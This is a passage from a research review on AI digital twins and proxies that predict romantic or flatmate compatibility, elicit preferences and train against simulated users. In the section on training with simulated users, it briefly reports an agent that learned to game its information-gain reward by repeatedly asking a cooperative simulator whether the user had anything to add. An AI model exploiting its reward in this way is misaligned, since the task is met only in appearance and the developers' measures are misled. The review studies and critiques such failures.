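- If the twins act much as their owners would, and the owners are predictable when it matters, the simulated interaction will be close to the real one.
- The proof assumes that the observer gives similar ratings to similar interactions, so its ratings of the two will also be close.
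- The score is a weighted sum of the ratings, so the scores will be close as well.
- Once the error is less than half the gap between any two candidates' scores, the simulation ranks the candidates in the correct order.
- With the correct rankings, a standard algorithm finds the correct stable matching, meaning one in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners they have.

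The proof defines the "true" score as the observer's weighted rating of the real interaction, so it doesn't show that the score approaches how much the two people actually like each other. In the CANDOR results, perfect twins would raise the correlation from 0.277 to 0.321, the figure the same model gets from real calls. The theorem doesn't address the remaining gap, where Ye and colleagues found the main problem.

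It also assumes that ε can approach zero. Shang and colleagues expect user feedback to achieve this, but ε is the worst error over every possible situation, and feedback covers only the situations that users see. The last step of the proof assumes that there is only one stable matching, but people with different rankings of each other can have several. There is only one if both members of every pair use the same joint score, but then Ruth and every candidate would have to want each other equally.

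Shang and colleagues tested the system on data from speed-dating events at Columbia University. They report 8,378 dates, but this counts each date twice because both people filled in a form. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), which analyses the same events, counts 4,184 pairs among 551 people after cleaning.

One measure Shang and colleagues used was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair who matched gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. With only the information from before the dates, the observer scored 0.60 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.61. On F1, which balances missed matches against false alarms, the observer scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.66. The weighted combination of ratings, the score the theorem covers, did worse on both measures (0.57 and 0.64). These differences are too small to support the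 researchers' claim that their methods exceed the baselines. The events produced rating forms but no transcripts, so nobody can use them to test whether the simulated dates resemble the real ones.

A second test, on 170 married or divorced couples, also doesn't show whether simulated conversations predict how couples get on, because the observer's prompt included the couples' answers to 54 questions about their relationship as well as the simulated scenes. The observer distinguished married from divorced couples with an AUC of 0.92, while logistic regression on the answers alone separated them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

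*CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on the Columbia data. Its 551 twins each have separate modules for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals, which compete to shape the twin's replies. After eight-turn dates, the twins' decisions correctly predicted whether the real pair matched 77.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the next best system. But this figure uses preferences from all of the study's time points, including some after the real dates. With only the preferences from the first time point, accuracy was 58.9%. A service deciding whom Ruth should meet has only the earlier information, unless its twins can forecast how her preferences will change.

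In *Cognibit*, a later paper by much the same team, Ye and colleagues report that a simple scoring formula beat the 58.9%. It reached 65.7% on the Columbia data using only information from before the dates and no language model. Accuracy depends on how often people match. If four dates in five end without a match, a program that always predicts "no match" is right 80% of the time.

*CogniPair* also showed 20 people recordings of their own twins on simulated dates. The participants agreed with 74% of their twins' choices and rated the twins' behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for accuracy. They found the twins plausible, but they never met the partners, so the study didn't test whether the twins chose well.

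*Cognibit* describes the only evidence from actual use, a 14-day pilot with 20 people. Eight participants met someone in person, and six of the 18 meetings went badly. There was no control group, and three quarters of the participants came from anxiety support groups, so the pilot can't show whether the twins picked better partners than chance would have. Ye and colleagues call the effect on real behaviour the critical open question. They also found that ranking candidates with twin conversations took about 323 seconds per user, while the profile formula took under three milliseconds.

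### Simulated crises for couples

Existing couples provide a different test, because their personas can include how they treat each other. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the twins of real couples through turning points such as a relocation or an argument and its aftermath. A "Scene Master" model sets each scene and offers three or four possible actions, and the twins take turns picking one. After each scene, the model estimates how committed the couple are.

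The researchers had follow-up data from two years later on 101 couples. A model given only the personas correctly predicted whether a couple would still be together 48.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. With the simulated scenes, accuracy was 64.4%. The interval for the 15.8-point gain runs from 2.3 to 29.3, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

The comparison favours the simulation because its prediction was the most common answer from five complete simulations, while the baseline was a single prompt. A model that spent as long reasoning about the personas might have closed some of the gap. A coin toss may also be too easy a standard. If two thirds of the couples stayed together, predicting that every couple would stay together would beat the simulation.

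A separate analysis of 71 couples compared the average commitment score of couples whose relationship had advanced, for instance to marriage, with that of the rest. The simulation increased the difference between the two groups, but only from 0.06 to 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Yue and colleagues note that the data came from a study of substance use, which left the personas with limited information about the relationships.

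### Attraction that is specific to the pair

Psychologists have a more basic objection to predicting attraction in advance. How much one person wants to date another has three parts: how much the first person tends to like people, how much people tend to like the second, and any extra liking that those two tendencies don't explain. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5 out of 9. Anna usually gives one point less than average, and Ben usually receives two points more, so we would expect her to give him a 6. If she gives him an 8, the extra two points are specific to the pair, and this is the part that matching services charge to find.

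*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested whether people's desire for each other can be predicted, using speed-dating events with 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One to two weeks before an event, each student completed a questionnaire on traits and preferences such as personality, values and what they wanted in a partner (182 measures in the first sample and 112 in the second). The students then each had about a dozen four-minute dates and rated their desire for each partner.

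The largest share of the variation in desire, 31% to 36%, was specific to the pair. Popularity accounted for 23% to 26%, and people's general tendency to like others for 12% to 14%. The researchers then used random forests, a machine-learning method that can find complicated combinations of traits without anyone specifying them. The method predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in people's tendency to like others and 7% to 27% of the variation in popularity, but essentially none of the variation in pair-specific desire. Most of the models of pair-specific desire did worse than guessing the average for every couple.

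The method probably did not cause this failure. Random forests found the relevant combinations of traits in artificial data where attraction depended on them. They also predicted 16% to 29% of real pair-specific desire from ratings people made just after the date, mainly of how much chemistry they had felt. This is a much easier task, since chemistry and desire are closely related and people rated both at the same time.

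Joel and colleagues suggest that researchers may not have measured the right traits yet. Pair-specific desire may also come from thousands of tiny effects that only a huge sample could detect, or from what happens on the date itself, which nobody can know beforehand. They add that their participants were all students of about the same age, so a more varied group might show predictable matching by age or background.

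Pair-specific liking also predicts what happens after a first meeting. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) combined three speed-dating studies that followed people afterwards. People who especially liked a partner at the event, beyond what popularity and general tendencies would explain, were more likely to contact them, spend time with them and still be interested later. The odds ratios were between 1.43 and 1.75, where 1 means no relationship. So a few minutes together gives people information that a long questionnaire beforehand did not. A later study, summarised in *Critical Review of the Literature Regarding the Selection of Long-Term Romantic Partners*, followed 208 single people and 1,065 potential partners for seven months. It also found that people's views of a particular partner predicted romantic interest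 better than their own personality and other traits did.

*Machine learning meets partner matching* finds that people's own traits explain nearly all of the predictable variation in how good their relationship is later, and that the partner's traits and the similarity between the two add nothing. If that is right, a twin could forecast its owner's long-term happiness in a relationship without helping them choose a partner.

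The twin experiments are only a partial answer to the objection. Joel and colleagues used questionnaires, whereas the CANDOR twins also drew on recorded speech. The way people talk may reveal things they wouldn't put on a form, and the partial correlation of 0.156 suggests that it does. So the failure of questionnaires doesn't prove that simulated conversations will fail too.

But this extra information may not be about the match between two people. Each person in the CANDOR test had only one to three past ratings, which give a rough estimate of how generous or likeable they are. Speech excerpts could improve that estimate, because someone who is warm and funny in three calls will probably be warm and funny in a fourth. The swap controls can't rule this out, because they replaced both speakers at once. The size of the correlation doesn't rule it out either. In Joel and colleagues' first sample,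 a program with perfect information on everyone's general tendencies, and none on particular pairs, would reach a correlation of about 0.62 with people's desire for their dates.

Each person in the CANDOR test also met only one partner in the calls the researchers set aside, so the data can't show whether a pair got on because they matched well or because both people were likeable. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record a speed-dating event, simulate every possible pair, and subtract each person's general tendencies from both the real ratings and the twins' ratings. If what remained of the twins' ratings predicted what remained of the real ones, the simulation would reflect something specific to the pair.

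## How can an agent draw out a preference by asking?

Ruth's proxy can ask her whether she minds a radio at breakfast instead of guessing. Her answer can add information that isn't on her card and that no simulated conversation could supply. But a proxy could ask hundreds of questions about flatmates, and her patience is limited. Researchers have used language models to learn more from each answer and to choose the next question. They have also let agents practise on simulated people.

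### Proxies that bid at auction

Economists faced this problem long before language models. In a combinatorial auction, people bid for bundles of goods, and a bundle may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A stylus is worth little without a tablet, and a second tablet adds little to the first. Six items make 64 possible bundles (including the empty one), and few bidders would want to price them all.

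Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, gave each bidder a proxy. The auctioneer deals only with the proxies, and a proxy can put three kinds of question to its bidder:

- A value query asks what a particular bundle is worth to her.
- A demand query offers her a bundle at a given set of prices and asks whether she would rather have a different one.
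- A free question can be about anything, such as what she wants the tablet for.

The proxy keeps a list of bundles and their values, known as an XOR bid, which is its current belief about the bidder. It values any bundle b by the most valuable listed bundle that b contains:

v(b) = max v(b′), over all listed bundles b′ contained in b

Suppose the list has the tablet at $400 and the tablet with the stylus at $500. The tablet with headphones is then valued at $400, unless the bidder's answers show that she would pay extra for the headphones.

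In each round of the auction, the auctioneer collects the proxies' lists, finds the division of the goods with the highest total value, and sets prices. Each proxy then reports whether its bidder is satisfied with her bundle at her price. If she isn't, the proxy updates its list for the next round. The auction ends when every bidder is satisfied.

The baseline was a proxy that uses a learning method from 2004 and no language model. It starts with an empty list and makes a demand query. Suppose the bidder answers that she would rather have the tablet, stylus and headphones. The proxy asks what they are worth (a value query), and she says $500. It then leaves out one item at a time and asks again. The bundle is still worth $500 without the headphones, so the proxy drops them. It keeps the stylus because the bundle is worth only $400 without it. The proxy then adds whatever remains to the list.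 If the bidder answers consistently, this method eventually learns all her values exactly, but each new entry can take as many value queries as there are items.

Huang and colleagues compared this baseline with three proxies that use a language model. They measured efficiency, the total value of the bundles people end up with as a percentage of the highest possible total.

| Proxy | Interactions with the bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
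|---|---|
| Older learning method | 10 |
| Language model chooses the queries | About 10 |
| Language model also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
| The same, starting with one free question | 2 |

The saving came from the model's guesses about the value of bundles nobody had asked about, and then from a single free question. Letting the model choose the queries saved nothing. The proxy reports only 75% of each guessed value, because an overestimate could make the bidder overpay.

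The language model's guesses help less when the aim is to learn the bidder's values exactly. The researchers also built a hybrid that uses the model for ten rounds, then switches to the older method and gradually gives the model's guesses less weight. Compared with the older method, the hybrid came close to the bidder's values much sooner but needed about ten more interactions to learn them exactly.

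All the bidders in these auctions were simulated. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 27 bidders, which included dollar values for some bundles and a rule for working out the rest. The same model then answered as the bidders and made the proxies' guesses, so a proxy only had to guess how another copy of itself would fill the gaps in a description. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google model gave similar values when it read the same descriptions, so the values don't depend on one company's model. But real bidders might not have such tidy rules. The simulated ones always told the truth and took their answers to value queries from a fixed list, so they never contradicted themselves. The comparison also counts a free question as one interaction, although answering it may take more thought than accepting or rejecting an offer.

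The researchers left tests with people to future work, and related projects have also used simulated users. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar proxy to course allocation. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built an agent that asks people about their investment preferences in conversation. In tests with simulated personas, it recommended better portfolios than earlier methods after only a few questions.

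*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) casts doubt on the guessed values. It compares two ways of asking a model about a user who has been described to it. One prompt asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other describes two priced offers and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Suppose the model answers the first prompt by saying that a bidder would pay up to $400 for the tablet and $150 for the headphones. If the tablet costs $350 and the headphones $120, she gains $50 from one and $30 from the other, so the answer to the second prompt should be that the headphones would have to be $20 cheaper. The models' answers to the two kinds of prompt aren't consistent in this way. A proxy's estimate of its owner's preferences could therefore depend on which prompt the developer chose.

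### Choosing the next question

The language model in the auctions had no rule for identifying the most informative query. Statisticians use expected information gain for this, and *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies it to the questions a language model asks about a task.

Suppose Ruth's card leaves four equally likely profiles. She is either a light or a heavy sleeper, and she wants either company or solitude at home. Four equally likely possibilities amount to two bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain of a question q is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it:

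EIG(q) = H(T) − Σ p(a) H(T|a)

Here T is the profile that fits Ruth, H is the uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible answers a, each weighted by its probability p(a).

If the proxy asks whether she is a light sleeper, two profiles remain whichever answer she gives. That leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the question yields one bit of information.

If the agent asks whether she wants a flat that is both quiet and solitary, a yes fits only one of the four profiles. She has a one in four chance of saying yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a three in four chance of saying no, which leaves three profiles, or 1.58 bits. The expected gain is 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58), or 0.81 bits. The even split is better because it gains 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield.

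These figures hold only if Ruth always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the even split yields only 0.53 bits.

To choose a question, the proxy needs to predict how Ruth would answer it under each set of preferences she might have, and a language model can simulate those answers. Using a twin to choose questions is much safer than letting it answer for her. If the predictions are poor, Ruth wastes time on an uninformative question, but the proxy still records her own answer.

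Poor predictions can also stop the proxy from asking. Suppose the evidence about whether Ruth wants company is evenly balanced, but the model puts the chance that she does at 97%. It will calculate that asking her yields at most 0.19 bits of information, when the true figure is 1 bit, and will probably ask about something else. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method for choosing questions in this way and says a key challenge is making the calculated gain match the model's actual uncertainty.

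A question can also be informative about Ruth without helping her find a flatmate. Her taste in opera may divide the profiles evenly but have no bearing on the choice. *VISTA* (2026) addresses this by scoring each survey question on how much it is expected to improve predictions of the person's answers to particular later questions. The system stops asking when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start, so people whose first few answers are revealing answer fewer questions.

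### Practising on planted preferences

An agent can also learn to ask good questions by trial and error, but it may need thousands of conversations, and few people would sit through its early attempts. Developers therefore use simulated users. They write a preference into the simulated user's prompt and hide it from the agent. Because they know the preference, they can check whether the agent's final answer satisfies it.

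*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind. In its question-answering task, GPT-4o plays a user who has a request and one to three planted preferences. The assistant asks one question per turn and, after each reply, drafts a full answer to the request. GPT-4o also acts as the judge, checking each draft against every planted preference. The conversation ends when a draft passes or after ten turns.

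In one example, the user wants restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, so it found the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about the regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and found the preference with its fifth question.

Success rates ranged from 32% to 98% across the benchmark. With three planted preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. Some of these successes may be due to luck, because an assistant gets up to ten attempts in each conversation.

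In a separate task on summarising texts, the researchers also tested a more active user, who could comment on a draft summary instead of answering the assistant's question. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%, so the assistants could usually satisfy a preference once the user raised it. In the question-answering task, however, the most common errors were neglecting a preference the assistant had already uncovered or applying it only partly. For example, Ruth's proxy could ask about the radio and still recommend the man who plays one.

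*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the planted preferences harder to recognise by having simulated travellers only hint at what they want. One who prefers direct flights might mention a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit. The traveller gives a hint when the agent asks about something relevant, or after several turns without progress. The agent then has to choose flights, hotels and so on from lists in which most options are wrong.

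On average, the models' answers satisfied everything the traveller wanted only 20% of the time. The best option in each category scores 1, other acceptable options score 0.8 and the rest score 0. The results for two of the models show that finding preferences and choosing well can come apart:

| | Preferences revealed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one choice per category | 27% | 0.33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, one choice per category | 34% | 0.31 |
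| GPT-4o, several choices allowed | 15% | 0.71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, several choices allowed | 42% | 0.61 |

When the agents could suggest several options, only the best one was scored. GPT-4o then got the highest score after hearing just 15% of the preferences, presumably because a longer list is more likely to include something suitable. A good recommendation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has discovered what the person wants. Both benchmarks tested models that are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

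### Training on simulated users

The same kind of simulated user can provide the reward for training. For *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 personas, four for each of 32 planted preferences. One persona is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants somebody to listen and withdraws if the assistant gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 plays her for up to eight rounds and then rates the conversation from 0 to 1.

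The researchers adapted a standard training method called GRPO. The assistant holds several conversations with the same persona, and the training strengthens whatever it did in those that scored above average. The size of each adjustment depends on

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the conversation's score, μ is the average score for that persona, and σ measures how widely the scores vary. A handful of conversations gives only a rough estimate of σ, so the new method calculates it from all the personas with the same planted preference.

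Wang and colleagues then tested the assistant on 100 new personas, counting a score above 0.7 as a success. It succeeded in 64% of conversations, compared with 55% after training with ordinary GRPO and 39% after training with a method that combines scores across all personas. They report no confidence intervals, and no person checked the ratings.

The preferences may also have been less hidden than the design suggests. The researchers list only the preference and the persona's planned reactions as withheld from the assistant, so the assistant seems to have seen the student's background story. That story already mentions that she wants to talk about feeling worn down and doesn't want another list of things to improve.

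In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to offer help without being asked. The hard part is knowing when an interruption is welcome. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each of 1,000 personas based on US census statistics. At various moments in that week, an assistant proposed an action, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome, why, and what they would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

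After training, a small model correctly decided whether to speak at 82% of such moments, up from 14%. Increasing the number of personas from 100 to 1,000 brought no further gain, possibly because the extra personas mostly repeated preferences the others already had.

The researchers then kept the assistant the same and changed the model that played the users:

| Model playing the users | Correct timing | Users' rating of the help (0 to 1) |
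|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 0.95 |

GPT-4.1 had also produced the training data, so the assistant had partly learned the patterns of that one simulator. The users simulated by Llama disagreed most with the assistant's timing but still gave the assistant the highest ratings.

An agent can even learn to exploit a simulator. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for the information it obtained from a simulated user with a hidden goal. It soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the cooperative simulator would then reveal the next part of the goal. The researchers had to train the agent with a stricter simulator to get specific questions.

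### Do the results carry over to real people?

A planted preference is a sentence in the simulated user's prompt, so the simulated user can always put it into words and will normally reveal it, or at least hint at it, when the agent asks the right question. These experiments therefore mainly test preferences that are hidden because nobody asked about them. They show little about how an agent would handle Ruth's unease about certain candidates, which she can't explain, or her loneliness, which she might deny. They can't cover parrots, on which she has no view yet, because a planted preference exists before the conversation starts.

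Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that they are more polite and ask more questions than people doing the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real users. The simulators made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

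Model judges are another source of error. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted preferences about how an agent should work, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. Its model judges' ratings of the conversations correlated with people's ratings at between 0.52 and 0.78. This agreement is high enough to be useful for comparing systems, but an agent trained to get high ratings from such a judge could still learn some habits that people dislike.

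*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether this training helps real people. The researchers trained copies of the same assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another had extra training on what real people had typed to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to talk to the assistants and say which they preferred.

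People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2 points), so the training had no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator in 58.1% (±3.8 points). Suh and colleagues think the results differ because the role-playing model is predictable. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and an assistant trained only with cooperative users is unprepared for this.

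Better role-playing of users helped somewhat in an automated test based on real requests. An assistant trained with the simplest role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 55% of the time, and adding real opening messages and personality descriptions raised this to 61%. Training with the simulator that had learned from real messages raised it to 68%, or 75% when that simulator used a larger model, while larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. The study measured general helpfulness, not whether the assistant discovered hidden preferences. But Wang and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues both trained their assistants with role-playing models, so their gains may shrink when real people use the assistants.

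Xuan and colleagues included 34 people in their study. When shown pairs of replies to everyday situations, participants chose the personalised one 62% of the time. However, the researchers had personalised these replies for the invented personas, not for the participants. The result suggests that people in general like such replies, but it doesn't show that the assistant can discover what one person wants. In a second part, the assistant adapted to each participant's feedback over ten interactions, and people rated it higher than a fixed version for trust and satisfaction. This comes closer to testing whether the assistant can learn an individual's preferences, but the participants were split between three versions, leaving about 11 people in each group.

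### Checking against real choices

An older approach used real choices to correct simulated users. In *AgentCF*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) built agents for both Amazon customers and products. A customer's agent chose between two CDs, one of which the customer had bought. If it chose wrongly, the model rewrote the agent's description of its tastes and the CD's description of the people it suits. The agents of later customers read the revised CD description, so information about tastes spread between people who bought the same things.

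The researchers then tested whether an agent could pick out its customer's next purchase from ten items. In one set of 100 CD buyers, the basic version ranked the right item first 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance and 13% for a conventional recommender trained on the same customers. Agents that were shown the purchases without first having to guess them scored only 12%, which suggests that having their guesses corrected helped. But a conventional recommender trained on all 94,000 customers reached 58%. The test compared predictions with what real people bought, though a purchase is an imperfect guide to what someone wants, and the small samples make these figures imprecise.

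A much larger study suggests that individual preferences are hard to use even when people have stated them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. They trained one model to adapt to each person's own ratings and another on everyone's ratings. In blind conversations, people preferred both of these models to an untrained model and to a model with a description of them in its prompt. But the model that adapted to each person's ratings did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's. Most of the benefit came from preferences people share, although the gain from personal ratings may also have been small because tastes changed over the two years.

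Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones, but they matched an individual's judgements far less closely than that person's own consistency would allow. A developer could reasonably use such simulations to choose between two versions of a questioning agent, but would need Ruth herself to judge whether the agent had understood her.

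Asking can also be unwelcome. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 Americans compared direct answers to users' messages with replies that asked a question back, and most often preferred the direct answer. They were more open to follow-up questions when the user wanted advice or faced a dilemma. But participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from chat history or demographics.

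A proxy could respect both wishes by giving Ruth a provisional shortlist along with each question and letting her comment on either. The more active simulated users in the experiment by Tsaknakis and colleagues got better summaries this way. The researchers doubt that real users would often stay so engaged, though people choosing someone to live with have more reason to than most.

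## Can seeing a simulation help people work out what they want?

Suppose Ruth reads the transcript of her proxy's conversation with the man with the parrot. The proxy liked the bird at once, but Ruth realises that she would hate living with it. Her reaction is new information because it comes from her rather than her card. It is harder to tell whether she disliked the idea all along, because people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them.

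### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet they would rather play in each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But in the six pairs the researchers report, which have no bets in common, 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

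Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the chances of winning count for more. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since few students made the opposite reversal. The effect persisted in a later experiment, where 14 students played for cash after long instructions and several chances to revise their answers. When they had picked the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. One student picked the safe bet all three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 500 to 650. In a transcribed interview, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

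*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how two economists tried to discredit these reversals and instead reproduced them. Later experiments eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people choose flatmates often enough to get that kind of practice.

These students' choices gave one ranking and their prices gave the opposite one, with nothing to show which was the true one. Their preferences were unlike a body temperature, which any sound method would measure at about the same value. A twin that reproduced both answers perfectly wouldn't show which ranking was true either. Similarly, asking Ruth's twin which candidate it would pick could point to a different candidate than asking how much rent it would give up for each, and both answers could match what Ruth would say.

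Slovic describes a similar split over road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. People seem to give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they fill in a figure, perhaps because a choice based on that feature is easier to justify. So Ruth might turn down a radio lover who offers an extra £60 a month, yet answer "£40" when asked how much extra monthly rent would make up for the radio.

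Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences on the spot when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include jobs, homes and surgery. Some preferences may already be settled. Ruth would probably object to smokers however the question was worded, but her view on parrots might depend on the wording.

### Shoppers who don't know enough to have a preference

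Sometimes people have no preference because they don't know what the options involve. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots. If she has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on the sole), an agent learns nothing by asking her what depth she wants.

Their model of a shopper, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics. It sorts the features of a product by what the shopper needs before she can form a preference:

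- For a search feature, such as price, a question is enough.
- For an experience feature, such as whether a film builds its tension slowly, she needs to see examples.
- For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation.

The same feature can belong to different groups for different people. To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and answer questions about ten of its features. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. However, any written answer counted as a preference, and the study didn't test whether different examples would have led to different answers.

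The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help simulated shoppers. Each of the 300 shoppers is based on a real customer's history of clothing purchases, film ratings or book ratings. The target is the last item the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. The shopper starts with preferences on only a few features and forms another whenever the agent mentions a feature in the right way, for instance by explaining a credence feature. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

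None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. GPT-5.2 reached that figure for clothes but did much worse on films and books. The researchers also tried two changes on GPT-4.1-mini:

| Shopper picked the target | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given the customer's history | 34% | 24% | 14% |
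| GPT-4.1-mini, with full descriptions of the items it showed | 48% | 63% | 26% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 28% when it had to help the shopper form them, so finding items was not the main difficulty. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. They often described an example using only features the shopper already knew about. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones helped, but giving the models the shopper's history did not. Newer models have since come out and would probably score higher.

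CoShop also uses the histories to decide which features a shopper can answer questions about. If a customer bought items with a feature more often than expected from the catalogue, CoShop treats it as a search feature. It treats features that are rare in the catalogue as credence features. This rule is crude, since it treats all 100 readers as needing an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author.

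The bigger limitation is that the shopper's preferences are fixed in advance as the features of the target. An explanation can make the shopper aware of a preference but can never distort it. CoShop therefore measures how well agents teach, and assumes that whatever a shopper learns to want is what the customer wanted all along.

For Ruth, living with a parrot is like an experience feature. A simulated breakfast with the bird could serve as the example, but it has to be accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed shoppers items that didn't exist in 47% of its conversations, and the simulated shopper then told it to check the catalogue. Ruth would have nothing similar to check if the candidate's proxy wrongly portrayed the parrot as quiet.

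### Watching a simulated self

In Kim, Wu and Kim's *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents (programs that write and change software on request) read simulations of themselves and reacted to them. Each user supplied a recording of one of their sessions, and the system inferred from it what they had wanted, what they would accept and what had prompted each request. A simulated version of the user then replayed part of the session with three different agents, for up to three turns each.

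Before reading the replays, participants saw the agents' names and predicted which would handle the session best. They then read the three replays side by side with the names hidden, marked each message from their simulated self, and ranked the agents by which they would have preferred. Fourteen of the 16 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and 10 put a different agent first.

These counts alone can't show that the replays had any effect, because three agents can be ranked in only six ways. If everyone had ranked the hidden agents at random, about 13 of the 16 participants would have changed their ranking and about 11 would have changed their first choice. The participants probably weren't guessing, since they gave reasons for their rankings. The two rankings were also based on different questions, one about expected performance and one about preference, and a brand name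 could influence only the first.

Participants' written comments are more informative. Twelve said that a smaller, cheaper model had been good enough for their session. They learned this about the agents, and it could change someone's choice without changing what they want. Eight noticed differences in how the agents worked with the user. One preferred an agent that "listened to what I had to say" to another that kept proposing its own ideas. This is closer to a hidden preference, since the participant may never have thought to ask for a good listener. But the study had no comparison group that was simply asked about working styles.

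Participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five found their simulated self more formal or wordier than they were. Three said it kept insisting on something they would have dropped, such as a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. Still, 13 of the 16 agreed that it asked for things and reacted as they would. People may be generous when judging a simulation built from their own words.

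The simulated self is designed to request only what the person requested in the recording, so any new want has to come from the person reading the replay. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether reading a stranger's session with the same agents would prompt new wants as well as seeing a simulated self.

### Talking to future selves

Outside coding, the closest experiment is about major life decisions. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. Most talked to one or more simulated versions of themselves 30 years older, with an aged photo and a copy of their voice. Each future self had taken one of the options and described how life had turned out. The control group thought about the decision as they usually would.

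Some participants met only the self who had chosen option A, some only the self who had chosen B, and some both. A fourth group met both of these and a self who had chosen option C, which the software had suggested. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a self who had become a professor of bioengineering.

| Choice after the session | With future selves | Control group |
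|---|---|---|
| Switched to A (met only A) | 7 of 38 | 3 of 37 |
| Switched to B (met only B) | 6 of 39 | 1 or 2 of 37 |
| Switched to either (met A and B) | 13 of 38 | 4 of 37 |
| Chose a third option (met A, B and C) | 8 of 40 | 1 of 37 |

(The paper gives two different figures for the control group's switches to B.)

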